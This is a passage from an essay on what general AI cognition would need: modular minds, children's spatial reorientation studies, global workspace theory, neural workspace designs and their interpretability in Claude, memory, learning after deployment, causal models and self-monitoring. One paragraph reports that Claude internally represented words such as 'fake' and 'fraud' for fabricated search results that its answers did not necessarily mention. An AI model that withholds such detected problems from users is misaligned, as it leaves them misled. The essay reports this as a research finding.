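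Minsky's best-known example is a child stacking blocks, much like Simon's Sally. An agent called Builder makes a tower by switching on agents called Find, Get and Put, which in turn switch on simpler agents. Builder cannot see or grasp, and Find contains no information about towers. The ability to build a tower comes from how the agents are organised.

Builder can use Find only because a link between them already exists. Minsky proposed that when a person solves a problem, a new link called a "K-line" attaches to the agents active at that moment and can switch them on again later. A doctor who once treated a driver after a seizure might link medical agents to driving ones this way. However, this explains how a person remembers a useful combination better than it explains how the combination first arises. Minsky's theory was a sketch of a possible mind, with little experimental support.

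If he was right, a machine could have general cognition without any one part that understands everything. It would still need a way to form links that its designers did not build in.

### A toy in the corner of a room

Experiments on how people find their bearings seemed to show that toddlers don't combine what they know about a room's shape with what they know about its colours. Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room, 4 by 6.25 feet, with three white walls and one blue. They turned toddlers around until they were disoriented, then let them search. The room's shape narrowed the choice to two diagonally opposite corners, only one of which touched the blue wall. According to *The Developmental Trajectories of Children’s Reorientation to Global and Local Properties*, the toddlers ignored the blue wall and searched both corners equally often.

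*The hippocampus is not a geometric module* reports that rats in earlier experiments failed to combine shape and colour when searching, while human adults combined them easily. *A new biomarker to examine the role of hippocampal function* reports that children usually search as the rats did until about age six.

Young children are surprisingly sensitive to the shape of a room. In a nearly square room, where the distances between opposite walls differed by only 11 per cent, three-year-olds chose one of the two corners that fitted the shape on 66 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. *Spontaneous Reorientation Is Guided by Perceived Surface Distance* reports that they did no better than chance when the room was even closer to square. Children use this small difference in distance but ignore a bright blue wall, as one would expect if a module processed shape and had no access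 to colour.

In 1999 Hermer-Vazquez (formerly Hermer), Spelke and Alla Katsnelson proposed that language joins the two. A phrase such as "left of the blue wall" combines a direction with a colour. In their experiment, adults who repeated recorded speech aloud while searching, which occupied their language abilities, ignored the blue wall as toddlers had. Adults who repeated a clapped rhythm instead still used the wall.

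Later results weakened this conclusion. Children did use the blue wall when other researchers repeated the experiment in a room 8 feet by 12. In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that adults could use the wall while repeating speech if the instructions made the task clear. A wordless spatial task interfered at least as much as repeating speech did, and in a larger room neither task stopped adults from using the wall.

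Room size plausibly has this effect because distant landmarks are better guides to direction. If you step one foot sideways, a landmark 3 feet ahead shifts by about 18 degrees, but one 30 feet ahead shifts by only 2. Children between three and five can use distant buildings to find their bearings in open parkland, according to *Visual spatial cue use for guiding orientation in two-to-three-year-old children*. On this view, children weigh each cue by how reliable it is and have no mental module that handles shape in isolation.

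Language therefore seems to be a useful way to join two kinds of knowledge, but not the only one. The experiments suggest that machines would need a common format, whether words or numbers, for combining "left" and "blue" into one thought. They also suggest that a common format is not enough, because adults who could easily have described the blue wall still failed to use it in a small room when they were busy and had not been told what the task was.

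### The global workspace

In his global workspace theory, published in 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes work in parallel, mostly without our awareness, and that no central system does all the thinking. The processes compete to place information in a small shared workspace, and whatever gets in goes to all the others. Baars meant this as a theory of consciousness, but the mechanism could be useful even in a machine that has no experiences.

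The doctor's drive home shows how this might work. Vision puts the sight of a slumped, shaking driver into the workspace, which makes it available to all the other specialists. The medical specialist identifies a seizure. That diagnosis enters the workspace in turn, and the driving specialist uses it to infer that the other car may not brake.

Nobody had to decide in advance that a traffic problem needed medical advice, whereas a controller has to choose which specialist to call, which is hard when the connection is unexpected. Ordinary shared memory doesn't fully solve this problem either. *“Theater of Mind” for LLMs* (2026) points out that groups of language-model agents often share a store of information that each agent must check, whereas a workspace sends information out to them. The intelligence analyst's remark about the school in Minab was in a store that had to be checked.

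Many large language models use a "mixture of experts", in which a small program called a router sends each token to a few of the model's sub-networks. This does not amount to a workspace. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that the router selects experts, but nothing broadcasts one expert's result to all the rest.

Broadcasting helps only if the receivers can use what they receive. A tumour detector could do nothing with a description of a slumped driver.

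### Building a workspace

Researchers have tried two ways of giving specialists a common format. VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, proposed linking networks that engineers had already trained separately, for example for vision, speech and movement. A shared representation would translate between them. Training could use round trips, so it would need few matched examples. If *T* translates from one network's representation into another's and *T*′ translates back, training reduces

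‖*x* − *T*′(*T*(*x*))‖²,

the difference between the original representation *x* and what returns. Similar methods have aligned two human languages without any translated texts.

Translating a word into another language and back to the original does not guarantee that the translation is correct. A program could turn "dog" into the French word for "cat", then turn that back into "dog". The method works when the two representations have a similar layout, such as "cat" being near "dog" and far from "machine" in both. Representations of French and Japanese probably have similar layouts, because their speakers describe the same world, but those of liver scans and road scenes probably do not.

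VanRullen and Kanai predicted that a workspace would improve every module connected to it, particularly on unusual inputs, and let modules combine to do new tasks. In 2025 VanRullen and Hugo Chateau-Laurent reported a small success in combining modules for a new task. A controller learned to add two digits by repeatedly passing one of them through a module that adds 1, and it handled sums left out of training better than standard networks with more parameters. However, the modules in that experiment performed only very simple tasks.

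Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, trained the specialists together instead, so that they would learn a common language. In their method, each place in the workspace receives a weighted mixture of the specialists' messages,

*m* = Σ *a*ₖ*v*ₖ,

where *v*ₖ is the message from specialist *k* and the weights *a*ₖ add up to 1. The weights depend on how well each message matches what the workspace already contains, and a stricter version admits only the few best matches. Every specialist then updates its own state using *m*. Their example is a car in which an alert about a child in the street overrides routine steering.

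Connecting specialists through a workspace takes one link for each specialist, while connecting them directly takes one for every pair. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) adds that a common language would let one module replace another as sender or receiver. But Simon and Voss assumed that the specialists had not been trained together.

### Combining a message or passing it on

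A network may have a workspace without using it to combine information. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a way to check this, using a small language model. One module has facts about who holds each object, another has facts about where each person is, and they can communicate only through a workspace. The model needs both sets of facts to answer "Where is the football?"

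The modules could reach a correct answer in two ways. The first module might send the holder's name, and the second might look up that person's location in its own memory. Or the first might send the location itself, which the second passes on. To find out which happens, He and Wu replaced the message with one from a different case. In the original case, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other case, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

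| What the second module does with the new message | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Passes on the other case's answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

The answer was the equivalent of "hospital" in 97 per cent of cases with the replacement and 0.4 per cent without it. Training mattered as much as design. Two other models differed only in their training data, but one combined the information while the other passed it on. Both still answered correctly, and both failed when He and Wu cut the connection.

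This is strong evidence against premise 3 as a universal claim, at least if using a message together with one's own knowledge counts as understanding. But the worlds contained only four people, four objects and four places, and the modules had trained together. The same test would be more informative with a medical system and a driving system. If a message that a patient needs a heart unit were replaced with one from another city that the patient needs a burns unit, a driving system that combined the new message with its own map would head for the nearest burns unit in its own city, not the one in the city the message came from.

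### A workspace that nobody designed

Something like a workspace may also arise through ordinary training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude for representations of things the model could put into words. For each word, they measured how a slight change to the model's internal state would affect its chance of producing that word at any later point, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts.

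The researchers then altered these representations. Given a sentence asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally represented "spider" and answered 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of 50 two-step problems. This is evidence against the worry that models answer such questions only through remembered links between the first fact and the last, since a model relying on a remembered link from webs to 8 would still have answered 8.

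A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the replacements raised this to 101.

Other abilities did not depend on these representations. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it named French as the language but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active representations cut accuracy on two-step problems to near zero at the highest setting, but hardly affected Claude's ability to classify the mood of a text. Performance in mathematics fell much less when Claude wrote out its steps,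 presumably because the written steps served the same function as the workspace.

Anthropic was studying its own model, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6, a Chinese model. His remarks appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues list four conditions for a full global workspace: specialised modules, limited capacity, broadcast to every module, and selection that depends on what the workspace already contains. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations but want more evidence that these form a single workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate modules for such a workspace to connect.

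So Claude seems to have something like a workspace without modules, the reverse of the arrangement in the army truck. A language model may not need modules if it can combine its knowledge of different domains. It is less certain whether it does so unprompted. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) found that models that process images and text learned to represent what was in a picture early in training, but only later became reliable at selecting what a question required. A model can evidently have knowledge in a usable form without reliably retrieving it when needed.

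### Lasting memory

A workspace holds information only briefly, but people also use memories of what happened to them last week. According to Voss, the abilities narrow AI lacks include memory that updates as a system runs. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed a brain-based version of Baars's theory, similarly point out that a conversation does not change Claude's parameters, so it has no lasting memory of events in the way a person does.

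Claude seems to hold information over a gap within one text. In a preliminary experiment, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Suppressing the workspace made the model worse at predicting the last word when a long gap separated the two words, but not when they were adjacent.

For longer periods, engineers can let a model save notes and search them later, as current agents do. A hospital's records serve as a similar kind of memory for anyone who consults them. Storing information is therefore easier than retrieving it when it is needed. The remark about the school in Minab remained on record for years, but nobody retrieved it when it mattered.

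In a good test, researchers would tell a system once, in passing, that a clinic had opened in a former barracks. Weeks later, after thousands of unrelated tasks, they would ask it to review a list of military sites that included the barracks, without mentioning the clinic. They would give the same list to a copy that had never been told about the clinic, to check whether any objection to including the barracks came from memory or from general caution.

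General cognition probably does not require such a memory. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, yet he could still converse, reason and do crosswords. Few people would say he had lost his general cognition. But he needed others to look after him, and an AI system with the same limitation would need similar help with any job that lasted more than a day.

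### Learning after deployment

Molaison could still learn some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while looking at it in a mirror, and he improved over several days although he did not remember having done it. Remembering events and improving with practice are therefore different abilities, and a machine could have either without the other.

Voss and Jovanović consider it essential that a system learn while in use. Today's models can learn a good deal within a single task, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and can carry notes from one task to the next. Notes work well for facts and procedures that can be put into words, but they are a poor way to store a skill such as recognising a faint shadow on a new kind of scan.

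If the parameters change in use, learning a new skill can damage old ones, because the skills share parameters. Suppose an old task requires a parameter near 1 and a new task requires it near 3. Training on the new task alone moves it to 3 and ruins the old skill. Training on a mix of old and new examples may leave it at 2, which works well for neither. Training a larger network can often find values that suit both tasks, but engineers must keep testing the old skills to confirm that they still work.

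Buyers also have reasons to prefer a system that stays the same. If a cancer detector changed every night, the hospital could not rely on last month's tests of it. The fixed parameters that prevent such a system from learning are therefore partly a choice, not just a technical failing.

To test for learning after deployment, researchers could run two copies of an AI scan reader in a hospital that is replacing its X-ray machines. One copy would learn from biopsy results as they arrived, without help from engineers, while the other stayed fixed. The learning copy should become more accurate on the new machines without getting worse on the old ones. For general cognition, it should also learn a related task, such as reading scans of another organ, from fewer examples than the fixed copy would need.

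### A model of cause and effect

A machine can predict well from patterns without being able to predict the effects of an intervention. Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that autonomous machines need a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of possible actions. VanRullen and Kanai likewise wanted their workspace to support simulations of events that had not happened.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* when one observes *x*, while *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) is its probability when somebody makes *x* happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that children are crossing in front of 600 of every 1,000 stopped school buses. The lights flash on all 600 of these and on 100 of the others. Among the 300 buses with their lights off, no children are crossing, so

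*P*(children | lights off) = 0.

Now suppose the lights fail on every bus, and that this does not affect whether children cross. Then

*P*(children | do(lights off)) = 600/1,000 = 60 per cent.

A driving system that had learned only that flashing school bus lights go with children in the road would treat a bus with broken lights as safe to pass. A system that represented the lights as a warning about children, not the cause of their being there, would be more careful.

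Current systems have parts of a world model. Waymo can simulate how a street scene might unfold, and language models can explain why a bus has flashing lights. But a realistic video may still get causes wrong, and a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly had not learned the force that produces them. A system that explains something correctly may also fail to use that explanation when it acts.

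The slumped driver could be used in a test that also crosses domains. A distracted driver and one having a seizure may drift out of lane in much the same way. Sounding the horn might get the distracted driver's attention but would do little for the driver having a seizure. Researchers could simulate both cases and see whether a system sounded the horn at the distracted driver and kept extra distance from the other, without having met either situation in training. To choose correctly, the system would need to know what was causing the drift as well as what usually follows it.

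### Knowing when one is out of one's depth

Voss includes metacognition among the missing abilities, and Dehaene and Naccache treat self-monitoring as a requirement separate from the workspace. A system must monitor itself to ask for help. Generalist models are getting better at this but still guess too often, as RadLE's scoring of confident mistakes showed.

The right amount of caution depends on the consequences. If a correct answer is worth *g*, a wrong one costs *l* and declining to answer counts as zero, a system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds

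*l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, a system should answer only when its estimated chance of being right is above 90 per cent. The rule is useless if that estimate is wrong, and a change of equipment or surroundings can make it wrong without warning.

Models may sometimes represent a problem that they do not report. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude fabricated search results, its workspace contained words such as "fake" and "fraud", though these did not necessarily appear in its answer. Training might make models more likely to tell the user about such internal signals. It is not known how often a model produces one when a task is beyond its abilities.

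A fair test would mix familiar cases, cases altered by new equipment or bad weather, and cases that need knowledge from another domain, without marking which kind each one is. Researchers would compare the system's confidence with its accuracy for each kind.

Accurate confidence estimates would still not have helped with the ambulance blocking the road. The truck's driving system could have correctly reported an obstacle with 99 per cent confidence, but it had no sign that the situation raised a question beyond driving. A soldier who had forgotten the law on medical vehicles might still see the red cross, suspect that some rule applied and call someone who knew it. To pass the hardest part of the test, a system would also have to recognise that it was missing something and work out what kind of specialist to ask.
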